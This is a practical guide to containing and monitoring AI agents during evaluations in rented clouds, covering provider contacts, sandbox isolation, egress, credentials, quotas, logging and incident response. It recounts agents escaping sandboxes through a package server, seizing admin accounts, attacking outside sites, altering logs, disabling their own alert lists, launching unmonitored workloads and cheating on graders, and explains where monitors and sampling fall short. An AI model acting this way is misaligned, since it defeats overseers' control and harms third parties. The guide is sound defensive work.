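The best person to start with is the account engineer, the technical contact that large providers assign to bigger customers. This engineer may not know how the abuse system works but should know who does, and can usually arrange dedicated machines and quotas, which limit what an account can rent. Customers normally ask for higher quotas, but an evaluator may want a lower one so that a model that gets hold of the account's permissions can't create hundreds of machines. AWS tells customers to contact their account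 team if they have security requirements for a service it doesn't let them penetration-test.

Smaller customers may have no technical contact, and at a GPU cloud they may speak to a salesperson first. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of GPU clouds, complains that Lambda's 1-Click Clusters take more than one click because customers have to wait for approval. That wait is a good time for an evaluator to ask questions.

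Security engineers come next because they can answer questions about records, shared hardware and routes out of the machine. The evaluator can use those answers to write a short description of the test and send it to the abuse team, with any form the provider requires. It's better not to start with the abuse team, because a vague message about an AI that might attack things could worry them without telling them anything they can use.

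Lawyers tend to be slow, so they should hear about the test early. They only need to handle what the engineers can't promise, such as liability, exceptions to the acceptable-use policy and legal protection for good-faith testing.

A provider's technical staff are worth contacting even though their authority is limited, because they can give an evaluator accurate information and a person to call, and can make some changes to its account. An engineer usually can't change the contract, and a friendly reply from one team may not bind another. Microsoft says explicitly that it won't disable its automated defences for a penetration test. If a test is flagged, it helps to have the paperwork ready. Microsoft asks the customer to reply with its authorisation and a description of the activity, and says that keeping these documents at hand shortens the process significantly.

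Even the written rules sometimes need a person to interpret them. A page from Azure China, the version of Azure for the Chinese market, says customers don't need advance approval for a penetration test, but its next paragraph says they must get advance approval and give at least seven days' notice.

Staff can't usually look inside the customer's machines either. Lambda's employees don't enter customer environments without express authorisation, and customers do all the security monitoring of their own machines. The exception is Lambda's managed container service, which does give Lambda access. This lack of access mostly helps the evaluator, because it keeps test questions secret. It also means that an engineer who says the sandbox is sealed is describing how the network should behave, and hasn't checked what is running inside.

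Providers also make money from usage, which gives them a reason to recommend a more expensive service and little reason to suggest a lower quota. The evaluator should therefore request the lower quota without waiting for the provider to suggest it, and ask whether a cheaper setting would work as well as what the engineer recommends. I don't expect the conflict of interest to go much further, because a provider earns little from a single evaluation, and an attack launched from its network could harm its other customers and its reputation.

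### Questions and answers

A good answer to any of these questions is specific enough for the customer to check. The bad answers below are mostly reassurances that are too vague to check, though some may be true.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| With our settings, how could traffic still leave this machine? | A list that includes your own internal services, and a way to test each route | "It's behind a firewall." |
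| What can a program on this machine ask the control plane to do by default? | The name of the default account, its permissions and how to remove them | "Only what you allow." |
| Do you record outbound traffic? Is that switched on, and how long do you keep the records? | Separate answers for traffic and control-plane calls, with dates, and who can delete them | "We log everything." |
| What happens if one of our machines suddenly contacts 9,000 strangers? | Who gets the alert, how quickly, and whether the system cuts the machine off by itself | "We'll exempt your account." |
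| If you suspend us during a run, do the machines stop? Do we keep the disks and our logins? | A description of each stage, including how we could still stop the machines ourselves | "That won't happen." |
| Can you limit how many machines this account can create, and where? | A hard limit that only your staff can raise | "Set up a billing alert." |
| What do we share with other customers? | Separate answers for GPU machines, management machines, storage and network | "Everything is isolated." |
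| Who on your staff could enter our machines, and how would we know? | The roles, the approval each one needs and the record it leaves | "Nobody looks at customer data." |
| Whom do we call at three in the morning on a Sunday? | A number that we can try before the test, and a case reference | "Open a ticket." |
| Which of your rules covers this test? | The rule, and a written reply from the team that enforces it | "Other customers do this all the time." |

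An engineer may offer to exempt the account from the provider's alarm. This would prevent an unwanted suspension, but it would also switch off an alarm that doesn't depend on the evaluator's own set-up. It's better to leave the alarm on and make sure that someone who knows about the test receives it. A rough description of the alarm's thresholds is enough, and an engineer can reasonably decline to give the exact values because they would also be useful to attackers.

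The question about suspension is easy to overlook because suspending an account sounds safe. If suspension locks the evaluator out while the machines keep running, it makes matters worse. The evaluator could also lose the disks it needs to work out what the model did.

A provider's claim that "everything is isolated" may be true in a sense but leave out a detail that matters. On Lambda's 1-Click Clusters, customers don't share the GPU machines, but they reach them through management machines that run on hardware shared with other customers and separated only by software. An evaluator testing whether a model can break out of a virtual machine would want to know which kind of machine it was using. Lambda's *Security you can verify* also describes dedicated clusters that share no computing, network or storage. Customers can revoke Lambda's credentials at any time. Doing so protects the test's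 contents but may leave the customer with less help in an emergency, so that is worth asking about too.

A follow-up question is also useful when asking about Lambda's access keys. Lambda's engineers can't offer a read-only key, because every key has full access to everything the control plane can do. Ordinary members of an account can also launch and terminate machines, just as administrators can. The customer therefore has to keep keys off the test machines, and can use a separate workspace, since machines in one workspace can't directly reach those in another.

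### What to disclose and what to withhold

An evaluator can tell the provider most of what it needs to know without spreading dangerous knowledge. The provider needs to know which accounts and machines the test will use, when it starts and ends, what traffic to expect, what should never happen and whom to call. An evaluator could write: "From Monday at 09:00 to Friday at 17:00, an AI agent will attack twelve practice machines in this account. None of them should contact anything outside the account. If one does, please disconnect it and call this number." The provider may not agree to disconnect anything, which is a matter for the written agreement, but its staff would still know what a problem looks like.

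The evaluator can leave out the tasks, the prompts, the methods for getting the model's best performance, and the results. For a biology test, the provider doesn't even need to know the subject, only that the machines should have no internet access. AWS's form asks for a full description with risks, but the evaluator can describe the risk as "the agent may try to attack systems outside the account" without explaining how an attack might succeed.

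The location of the model weights is more sensitive than any of this. A message saying that an unreleased model without its safeguards will be on a particular machine next week could help a thief, and many people may read a support ticket. Only people who need to know this to protect the machine should be told, and the general description can say "an AI agent".

If a model finds a weakness in the provider's own systems during a test, the evaluator should stop and tell the provider's security team at once, as AWS and Microsoft both require. Microsoft also expects anyone who reports a flaw to keep it confidential until Microsoft tells them it is fixed.

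The evaluator should also consider what the model can read. Chan told Axios that models are learning to recognise when somebody is evaluating them. An engineer might label the machines "AI containment test" so that colleagues know to be careful, but if software on the machine can read that label, so can the model. The provider should keep the label in its case notes instead, and can give the machine a neutral name.

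## Setting up an isolated evaluation in a rented cloud

Once an evaluator knows a provider's defaults, it can build the test environment. Most of the work falls to whoever holds the cloud account, which may be the lab or an outside evaluator. The provider enforces some of the limits but rarely chooses them. The order of the steps matters because, for instance, a firewall rule gives little protection if a program inside the account has permission to change it.

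| Step | Who does it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open a separate account | Customer | A login or permission from the test account works in another account |
| Choose virtual machines or containers | Evaluator; the provider runs the hypervisor under a rented virtual machine | Programs that the evaluator didn't start appear on the host |
| Close egress | Customer sets the rules; the provider's network enforces them | A trial connection to an outside address succeeds |
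| Supply the software | Evaluator | The package server contacts the internet during a run, or holds files that nobody on the team put there |
| Issue credentials | Evaluator | A credential still works after its run has ended, or works from another run's machine |
| Limit machines and spending | Customer asks; provider enforces the quota and sends the alarm | The provider refuses requests for machines, or spending runs past the plan |
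| Store the records elsewhere | Customer; the provider records control-plane calls | Records have gaps, or a program in the sandbox can open them |
| Write the task and its scope | Evaluator, with the lab | A reference solution fails, or the model starts looking for targets elsewhere |
| Check every network path | Evaluator, preferably someone who didn't build the environment | Anything connects that shouldn't |

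### A separate account

A login or permission in one cloud account normally doesn't work in another, so a new account is a convenient boundary. AWS recommends isolated environments to limit the damage that a weakness in one can do elsewhere. The customer sets them up from a management account, which is also billed for them. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* similarly recommends giving higher-risk agents an account with its own identities, records and access controls.

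The boundary does little good if the customer then links the new account to the old ones. Such links include permission for one account to act in another, private connections between their networks, and shared stores of passwords. The customer should remove all of them except the link that lets the management account restrict or close the test account, and that link should give the test account no control over the management account. At large providers, a rule set through the management account, such as a ban on internet-facing load balancers, stays in force even if a model gains administrator rights in the test account. At a GPU cloud with no such hierarchy, a second ordinary account at least keeps the test away from the customer's other keys and machines.

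A model can also learn a lot from services that its sandbox shares with the rest of an organisation. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, in a sandbox whose only outside connections were internal relays to language models. They asked it to find out how and why they had deployed it. The agent identified AISI, the cloud provider and the full name of an employee. One request to a shared service returned more than a thousand names of customised models, which the agent used to work out a timeline of AISI's research.

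The researchers hardened the sandbox after each round, and the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways. They also point out that a very bare environment can make the agent suspect a test. Trying to hide the organisation's identity is therefore unreliable. It's easier to make sure the account holds nothing useful to the model, by using neutral names and giving the account no access to any service that lists other projects.

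### Virtual machine or container

Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let a program escape its container and get into the others. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and to escape, a program has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, which is usually harder.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* works with Inspect, AISI's open-source program for running evaluations. It offers ordinary containers for getting started, a container cluster for more complex environments and virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI also distinguishes between restricting a model's tools, protecting the host machine and controlling the network, and an evaluator has to decide on each separately. In Irregular's tests and AISI's own July test, the network was open, so the models didn't need to break out of anything.

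OpenAI originally gave each run its own container. On 9 July 2026, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine hosting their containers. OpenAI now requires a small virtual machine for each of these research workloads. Anthropic has also moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation, and uses unreleased models to attack them and find weaknesses it can fix.

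A container is probably enough when a model with its normal safeguards only needs to run calculations. A cybersecurity test, or any test of a model whose refusals have been removed, justifies a virtual machine for each run. The simplest approach is to rent each virtual machine separately, so that the provider's hypervisor isolates the runs. An evaluator that puts many runs on one large rented machine has to isolate them itself.

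The program that runs the test should stay outside the sandbox. Inspect, for example, calls the model from outside and sends the model's commands into the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need the model's API key. But AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of Inspect's documentation, explains that tool calls run in Inspect's main process and that only the work a tool explicitly hands over runs in the sandbox. If an evaluator writes a new tool and forgets to hand over its commands, the model's code will run in the main process, which has access to the keys.

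The same division applies on managed platforms. With Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, an evaluator can run each test in a sandbox on Modal or Daytona while Inspect runs on the evaluator's own machine. This saves the evaluator from managing a cluster, but their own machine needs as much protection as the sandbox.

### Closing egress without opening a side door

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, a cybersecurity evaluation gets no internet access. The environment may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the key for that service is kept outside the environment. Anthropic follows the same rules internally and has set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

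The customer should block traffic from rented machines in the provider's network, because a model that gains administrator rights can switch off a firewall inside its own machine. The rules should block all traffic by default and then allow the few permitted destinations. The customer should also check name lookups and the provider's own storage service separately, because some network rules exempt them.

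OpenAI now puts one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. It has also added controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. If an agent gets past one set, the other should still contain it, provided that no single administrator account can change both.

Software is the harder problem, because a test may need hundreds of packages that normally come from the internet. OpenAI had its package server for this reason. The design was reasonable, since it kept the sandboxes from contacting public sites directly and made installation more reliable, but the agents also got out through the server.

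OpenAI first tried to repair the package server. On 5 and 6 July, the company blocked the paths with the known flaw, restricted what agents could request and stopped giving new workloads the shared password. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic from these sandboxes and then removed the package server from the environment. Isolation then no longer depended on OpenAI having found every flaw in a complicated program.

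An evaluator can avoid using a server that fetches packages on demand by installing everything on the machine's disk image before the run. The evaluator must then guess which tools the model will need, which AISI concedes is hard. The next best choice is a large read-only library of packages. A separate machine downloads the packages, someone scans them, and the evaluator copies them to storage that has no route to the internet. For a high-risk test, the convenience of fetching packages on demand isn't worth the risk.

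The library also has to be read-only because agents in one run can leave material for agents in another. OpenAI's agents left notes on the package server, and on 19 July agents from a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left there. An evaluator should delete each machine after its run and start the next from a clean image.

OpenAI still lets high-risk workloads use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages when a specific task needs it, and other research can get live pages case by case. Agents misused that service in May, so it deserves as much suspicion as the package server.

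### When a test needs the internet

A sealed test may underestimate what a model could do for an attacker who is online. A lab that relies on the result could then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. For this reason, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* defends controlled internet access as sometimes critical.

*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that some observers thought AISI obviously shouldn't have allowed open internet access, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and now requires its staff to justify internet access each time.

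Published rates of incidents and unsanctioned actions differ widely. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a test of 500 runs would have at most about a 5 percent chance of an incident. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 41 in 500. Neither figure is a forecast, since most of AISI's cases came from one model and some runs had faulty instructions. But even Irregular's rate is a concern for an organisation that runs thousands of simulations for each model.

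Internet access makes a test more realistic in one respect, but it can also spoil the measurement. OpenAI found that its models cheated in training mostly by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. A model that looks up the solution gets a higher score without showing that it could have found the weakness itself.

The case for open internet access is weak for most tests. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, but a read-only library could have met much of that need. If a test is about using the live internet, the evaluator can run the main series in a sealed environment and then a much smaller series with a short list of permitted sites and a person watching. Permitted sites still carry risk. The most serious attack AISI's agents attempted, which failed, was on GitHub, a site almost any list would include. Anthropic will consider internet access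 for tests of its unreleased models, but first works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope.

### Credentials for one run

Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same password for the package server. Every agent that used it had the same access, and the password alone couldn't identify which run had made a request.

Each run should get its own credential, which works only from that run's machine and only for the files the run needs. For a four-hour run, it could expire after four hours and fifteen minutes. A stolen credential then exposes only one run for a short time, and if it appears anywhere else, that is a clear sign of trouble. The virtual machine usually needs no permission to use the control plane, so the customer should remove any permissions the provider attached by default.

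Short-lived credentials don't help if the model can issue itself new ones, as OpenAI's agents eventually could. The system that issues credentials should be in another account, and the sandbox should have no way to contact that system.

### A quota and a spending alarm

Suppose an evaluator wants 500 four-hour runs, 50 at a time, on machines that cost $3 an hour each. The runs take 2,000 machine-hours and cost $6,000. They fill ten batches, so the test lasts 40 hours, at $150 an hour.

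The matching quota is 50 machines of that type in one region, and zero for all other types and regions. Some providers count processors instead of machines, in which case 50 machines with 8 processors each need a quota of 400. The program that controls the test should run in a different account, so that it doesn't count against the quota. If one machine hangs and nobody replaces it, the remaining 49 need 44 hours to finish, a short delay that is worth accepting to keep the limit tight.

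A quota of 1,000 would be much more dangerous. A model that obtained permission to create machines could then spend $3,000 an hour and use up the whole budget in two hours.

The evaluator could set the spending alarm at $6,300, which leaves 5 percent for small extras. If the provider updates its billing figures every eight hours, the alarm may arrive up to eight hours late. In eight hours, 50 machines would cost another $1,200.

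| What happens | Quota of 50 machines | Alarm at $6,300 |
|---|---|---|
| A model requests 200 more machines while 50 are running | Blocks all 200 | Stays silent, because nothing extra is spent |
| All 50 machines keep running after the test ends | No effect | Goes off after 2 hours, plus any billing delay |
| One forgotten machine keeps running | No effect | Goes off after 100 hours, plus any billing delay |
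| A model contacts thousands of strangers from a permitted machine | No effect | Almost certainly stays silent |
| A thief uses the evaluator's key for the AI model | No effect | Stays silent if the model's operator bills separately |

The quota is more useful than the alarm because it prevents something, while the alarm only sends a message. The alarm is still worth having in case the quota has a gap, such as a forgotten region. It's a poor way to find a single stray machine, which a fixed deletion time for every machine handles better. Neither limit does much to protect the people a model might attack, since an attack from one permitted machine costs almost nothing.

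### The theft of METR's key

Model usage needs its own limit, as METR found in March 2026. METR (2026) disclosed in August that one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal virtual machine at AWS. The researcher had deliberately put the machine online behind a Google login. But a flaw in the application, which AI had largely written, silently disabled the login and left the system open to the public for several days.

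An attacker found it and got an agent to reveal the key it used to call a lab's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in free credits that the lab had given METR. That is 100 times the budget in the example above, and an average of almost $1,200 an hour.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing. Its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages, because large tests of unreleased models produce both. Not all users could see on its usage dashboard the requests the lab had rejected for exceeding its rate limits. And since METR wasn't paying, it had no natural limit on spending, and at the time no one could set a limit on that kind of key.

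The weak point was a METR key on a machine that METR didn't manage, not general carelessness about security. METR's managed systems had central logins, network isolation and monitoring, and it had published a description of its protections only weeks earlier (METR, 2026). The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data, and METR believes that the attacker obtained nothing beyond the one key.

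METR has since clarified its rules about putting its credentials on outside machines. It also reviews applications before researchers make them public, and has added spending alerts to keys where it can. Rules alone may not be enough, because researchers use personal machines when the official ones are slow to get or awkward to use. A ready-made test account would give them less reason to use their own machines.

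The lab that issues a key is in the best position to cap its use. If the lab can't, the evaluator can send all its calls through its own service and set the cap there. AISI's published engineering playbook includes such a service between researchers and model providers, for auditing and cost control.

### Records outside the model's reach

A model may have a reason to tamper with records that determine its score. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide from an automated grader how they had obtained an answer. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

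The evaluator needs records of the model's transcript, the network traffic and the control-plane calls. The program outside the sandbox can save the transcript, but the evaluator often has to turn on traffic logging. The evaluator should store all three records in a separate account, where the test account can add new entries but can't read, change or delete old ones. The test account shouldn't have read access because transcripts can contain passwords and answers that would help the model in a later run.

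The records need protection from outsiders too. In May 2026, METR accidentally left a way to query unpublished evaluation data through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to contain only material from less sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it. METR now keeps its public applications on infrastructure separate from its internal systems.

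### What the prompt should tell the model

Claude's instructions included a false claim that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to treat real companies as part of Irregular's simulation. Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still makes sense if the network turns out to be open.

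The prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions. AISI's prompt named the networks that its agents could attack and several systems that they couldn't. But OpenAI notes that the prompt didn't explain how the agents could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

Better instructions may help a great deal. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models could become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products. The experiments changed both together, so they don't show how much the instructions contributed. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some attacks when an organisation runs hundreds of thousands of tests, so the network still has to be closed.

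Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that can't reach their target tend to look for another one. The evaluator should run a reference solution after closing egress, because the new network rules may have broken the task. Some benchmarks include tasks that nobody has solved, and those tasks need the strictest containment. Anthropic has since added a deliberately broken exercise with no permitted solution to its own pre-release tests, to see what a model does when it gets stuck.

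Fictional names need checking as well. Irregular had a process for checking that its invented companies didn't exist, but it missed a little-known website with the same name as one of them. It now plans to repeat the check before each run, because people register new addresses all the time. An address ending in ".test" would be safer, since internet standards reserve that ending so that nobody can register it, but a model might recognise it.

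### The check before the first run

The person checking the environment should work from inside a sandbox with full administrator rights, because a model may obtain them. From there, they should try to reach an outside address, another run's machine, the control plane and the stored records. Every attempt should fail and appear in the traffic records. If an attempt fails but leaves no record, the logging is incomplete.

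This would have exposed Irregular's open connection in minutes. It wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the way out was through the package server. To find that kind of route, the evaluator has to list every service the sandbox can reach, then everything each of those services can reach, and continue until there is nothing new to add. Any service that can reach the internet counts as an internet connection, whatever its purpose.

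AI models can help with the search. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how engineers used advanced models to look for mistakes in AISI's own cloud platform. Anthropic wants evaluators to go further and use the model they are about to test. The model first reads the configuration and looks for weaknesses. It then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person supervises closely, and the trial runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

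A failed escape attempt is only modest evidence that the sandbox is secure, because the model may miss a route that it would find during a longer task, or may not try its hardest. A successful attempt is much more informative because it shows the evaluator a specific flaw to fix. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to outside systems being compromised.

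Time is the main obstacle. Irregular says evaluations typically have to be finished within 48 to 72 hours. The 40-hour test in the example would leave 8 to 32 hours for everything else, including analysis. The evaluator should therefore build and attack the environment with an older model before the new one arrives, and automate the connection checks so that they take minutes.

The automated checks then need to run again before every evaluation, as Anthropic requires. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several unrelated changes made over days or weeks, each of which looked harmless to the person who made it.

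## Noticing a run that goes wrong and stopping it

Even a carefully checked environment can fail during a run, so the run itself needs monitoring. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier, a program that checks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

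A classifier like this depends on what the customer can observe about the model. An evaluator using rented machines can also get observations from the cloud provider's layer.

### Signals from the customer and the provider

The transcript, which includes the model's reasoning and commands, is the best evidence of what the model is trying to do. The provider's signals are much weaker evidence of motive, and no network record could show that a model has decided a real company is part of a game. But these signals don't depend on what the model writes.

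| Signal | Source | What it can catch | What it misses | Who should get the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript monitor | Customer | A model planning to leave its scope | Disguised actions; runs that nobody connected to the monitor | Evaluator's and lab's on-call staff |
| Sandbox records | Customer | Unexpected programs; attempts to gain administrator rights | Much of what happens once the model controls the machine | Evaluator's on-call staff |
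| Egress | Provider's network | Contact with any address that isn't on the permitted list | Harm done through a permitted address | Evaluator's on-call staff and a named contact at the provider |
| New resources | Provider's control plane | Machines or load balancers that aren't in the plan | Anything created at another company | Account owner's security staff |
| Identity calls | Provider's control plane | A credential used from the wrong place or for the wrong purpose | A stolen credential used in a normal way | Account owner's security staff |
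| Spending | Provider's billing system | Machines left running | Almost any attack | Account owner |

The two groups of signals should be independent, so that one failure can't disable both. Greenblatt and the other outside investigators found that agents had made small changes to parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. This doesn't fully agree with OpenAI's account, in which the logs its monitors read were intact.

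A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable sign that a run is going wrong. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to.

Some activity never reaches a monitor. METR estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

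A monitor can also keep detecting problems while its alerts reach no one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases during ordinary engineering work, which Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates to 3 and 6 October 2026. In the first, the monitor kept recording its findings, but an agent had emptied the lists of people who received the alerts. The customer should keep those lists where no agent can edit them and have the monitor send a test alert every hour or so, so that people notice if alerts stop arriving.

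OpenAI has seen several other cases in which an agent remained monitored but launched a new workload with monitoring turned off. A customer could catch some of these by comparing the provider's list of running machines with the list of machines that report to the monitor, then finding out why any machine appears only on the provider's list.

However, if the customer sets up alarms on the provider's signals inside the test account, a model that gains administrator rights there can turn them off. The alarms belong in the separate account that holds the records.

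### What a sample of transcripts would have found

Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006. If it had instead read a random 1 percent of the transcripts, or about 1,410, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the affected runs. Each would have had a 99 percent chance of being left out, so the chance of leaving out all six would have been 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent.

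| Share of transcripts read | Number read | Chance of including at least one of the six |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% |
| 5% | 7,050 | 26% |
| 11% | 15,500 | 50% |
| 39% | 55,000 | 95% |

Even these figures are generous, because they hold only if the reader recognises the problem and if finding one incident counts as a success. The harmful Python package came from a single run, so a 1 percent sample had only a 1 percent chance of including that run.

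Sampling works much better for common problems. Someone who read 12 randomly chosen runs from AISI's 122 would have had about a 66 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 10 that included unsanctioned actions.

An egress alarm covers every run. Irregular's machines should have connected only to the service running the model, so an alarm on any other connection would probably have gone off in April, at or before the first affected run. But the alarm would miss a model that cheats or tampers with records inside its sandbox, or one that attacks a site the test allows, such as GitHub in AISI's case. At OpenAI, the sandboxes were supposed to contact the package server, so only an alarm on the server's own outbound traffic would have helped.

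Another way to close the sampling gap is to have AI models read everything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for doing this. Its first layer uses detectors that need little compute to look for patterns in the monitored model's internal activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5 percent of the activity these detectors clear still gets further review, in case they missed something.

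Reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's most advanced models skip the detectors and go straight to a reviewer model, which checks them at the end of each turn. An investigating agent then examines whatever the reviewer flags. OpenAI is moving towards reviewer checks at most 30 minutes apart.

When OpenAI replayed the July activity through this system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A real case from September is better evidence. A model in training got onto the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

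### Who may stop a run without asking

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew what had caused the alert and let the run behind the port sweep continue, but knowing the cause didn't make it harmless. OpenAI's later investigation showed that agents had gained administrator access to the package server on the evening of 26 June. Nobody at the company discovered this until 5 July.

A pause on 27 June would have let the responders inspect the server while nothing was changing it. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents that escaped in July used a different flaw. But the pause would have caused little disruption compared with what followed.

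OpenAI has since started paging staff at any hour for its most severe alerts, and those staff are allowed to end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

This rule would have stopped the June run, because the alert was clearly genuine. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets and five hours before responders began stopping runs.

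The rule depends on a person or program giving the alert the top rating. According to Help Net Security, neither of the October cases received that rating, and neither run stopped automatically. A port sweep inside a research network might not have received it in June either.

A simpler rule would suit a small evaluation. Anyone at the evaluator or the lab who receives an alert may pause a run without asking. Restarting it takes two people, one of whom wasn't involved in running the test. The monitor may also end a single run automatically, as Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to arrange. The written agreement should give the provider's staff advance permission to disconnect the test machines.

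### Halting runs and cutting egress

The first step is to halt every run that could have the same problem, including runs that look normal. OpenAI began with the active ExploitGym runs on 19 July and by the next day had blocked anyone from launching the evaluation. Halting the model itself took much longer. OpenAI reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down a little-used version it had missed. A lab that keeps a list of every copy of a model under test, and where each one runs, could halt the model far faster. OpenAI is now building tools to stop workloads by model, task or type.

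"Halt" should mean freezing a machine, because deleting it destroys evidence. The customer also has to suspend any automatic deletion. Scheduled deletion is a good precaution in an ordinary test, but here it could erase the disk that shows what happened.

The customer should next cut egress for the whole account, including connections through shared services. When OpenAI closed off its sandboxes on 20 July, it also deleted private links to the service that supplied web pages and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. If halting the runs takes more than a few minutes, the customer should cut egress while halting them. A network rule written and tested before the evaluation can take effect everywhere at once.

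### Credentials, evidence and stray resources

Responders then have to revoke the credentials the agents created as well as the ones the agents received. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made. Changing the original passwords wouldn't have closed those accounts. Responders also need to replace any key the system uses to issue new credentials, because anyone with a copy can otherwise keep making valid ones.

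Before rebuilding anything, the customer should copy disks, transcripts, traffic records and control-plane records to an account that nothing in the test can reach, and ask the provider to keep its own records past their normal deletion date. Evidence can be lost if this is delayed. According to OpenAI's timeline for 19 July, containers and disks that agents had created were deleted at 17:11, 26 minutes before responders began stopping runs. OpenAI doesn't specify who deleted them.

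After that, responders look for anything the agents created elsewhere. OpenAI terminated six containers that its models had started and disabled 311 software repositories that the models had used for messages. It also found that agents had used an account at another company to store files and credentials from 9 to 13 July. The Decoder reports that the agents had also compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. The customer should search every region of its cloud account, then search the transcripts for the names of outside services and check each one. Once the search was under way, OpenAI wiped the affected machines and began rebuilding the whole cluster, which is safer than trying to remove each change by hand.

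The last step is to warn third parties, but it shouldn't wait until the others are finished. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials before it knew that its own agents were the intruders, and the two companies then found that the same outside storage account appeared in both investigations. Anthropic's warnings went out after a weekend, which is a long time for a company when someone else has its passwords. An early warning can be short, covering only what the agents may have accessed and when, which credentials to replace, and whom to call.

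### What only the provider can shut down

| What has to stop | Who can stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent's next command | The evaluator, by stopping the program that runs the test; or whoever hosts the model, by refusing its requests |
| A program that the agent has already started | The customer, by freezing the machine; the provider, if the customer has lost control of it |
| Traffic leaving the account | The customer, through network rules; the provider, if an agent can change those rules |
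| An account whose administrator rights an agent has taken | The provider, or the customer through a separate management account |
| A program that has escaped from a virtual machine onto the provider's hardware | The provider |
| A program in another customer's account | That customer or its provider |

Refusing the model's requests is the quickest way to stop an agent from making new decisions, and the lab can do it without changing anything in the cloud account. But programs the agent has already started keep running, including any on other people's machines.

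When OpenAI's agents took over a container at Modal, for example, only Modal or the customer who owned the container could shut it down. An evaluator in OpenAI's position may have no contract with the provider it needs to reach, so its emergency list should include abuse contacts for the large providers as well as for the providers it uses.

The customer's own provider matters most when the customer can no longer trust its logins. The provider must then be able to tell the real customer from someone using stolen credentials. The two sides can agree in advance on a phone number for the provider to call back and a case reference stored outside the cloud account.

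### Tracing an agent to its operator

Hugging Face could contain the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, but it couldn't ask the operator to stop them.

The usual way to trace an attack is to give a provider the traffic's source address and the time, so the provider can look up which customer was using that address. This works poorly when the traffic passes through somebody else's machine. OpenAI's agents relayed some of their traffic through the Modal container, so a lookup would have led first to the container's owner, who had nothing to do with the test.

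Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way around this for agents that use a model hosted by another company. The victim can see the agent's actions, and the model's host has logs of what the model read, each linked to a customer's account. The method connects the two by planting markers, which the researchers call canaries, in something that the agent will read:

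1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, draws up a list of possible markers and secretly picks a few.
2. It puts them in a web page, message or file that the agent is about to read, and notes when the agent reads it.
3. It sends the chosen markers and a narrow time window to each participating model host.
4. Each host searches the sessions active in that window and ranks the ones whose input contains enough of the markers. The requester doesn't see anyone else's conversations.

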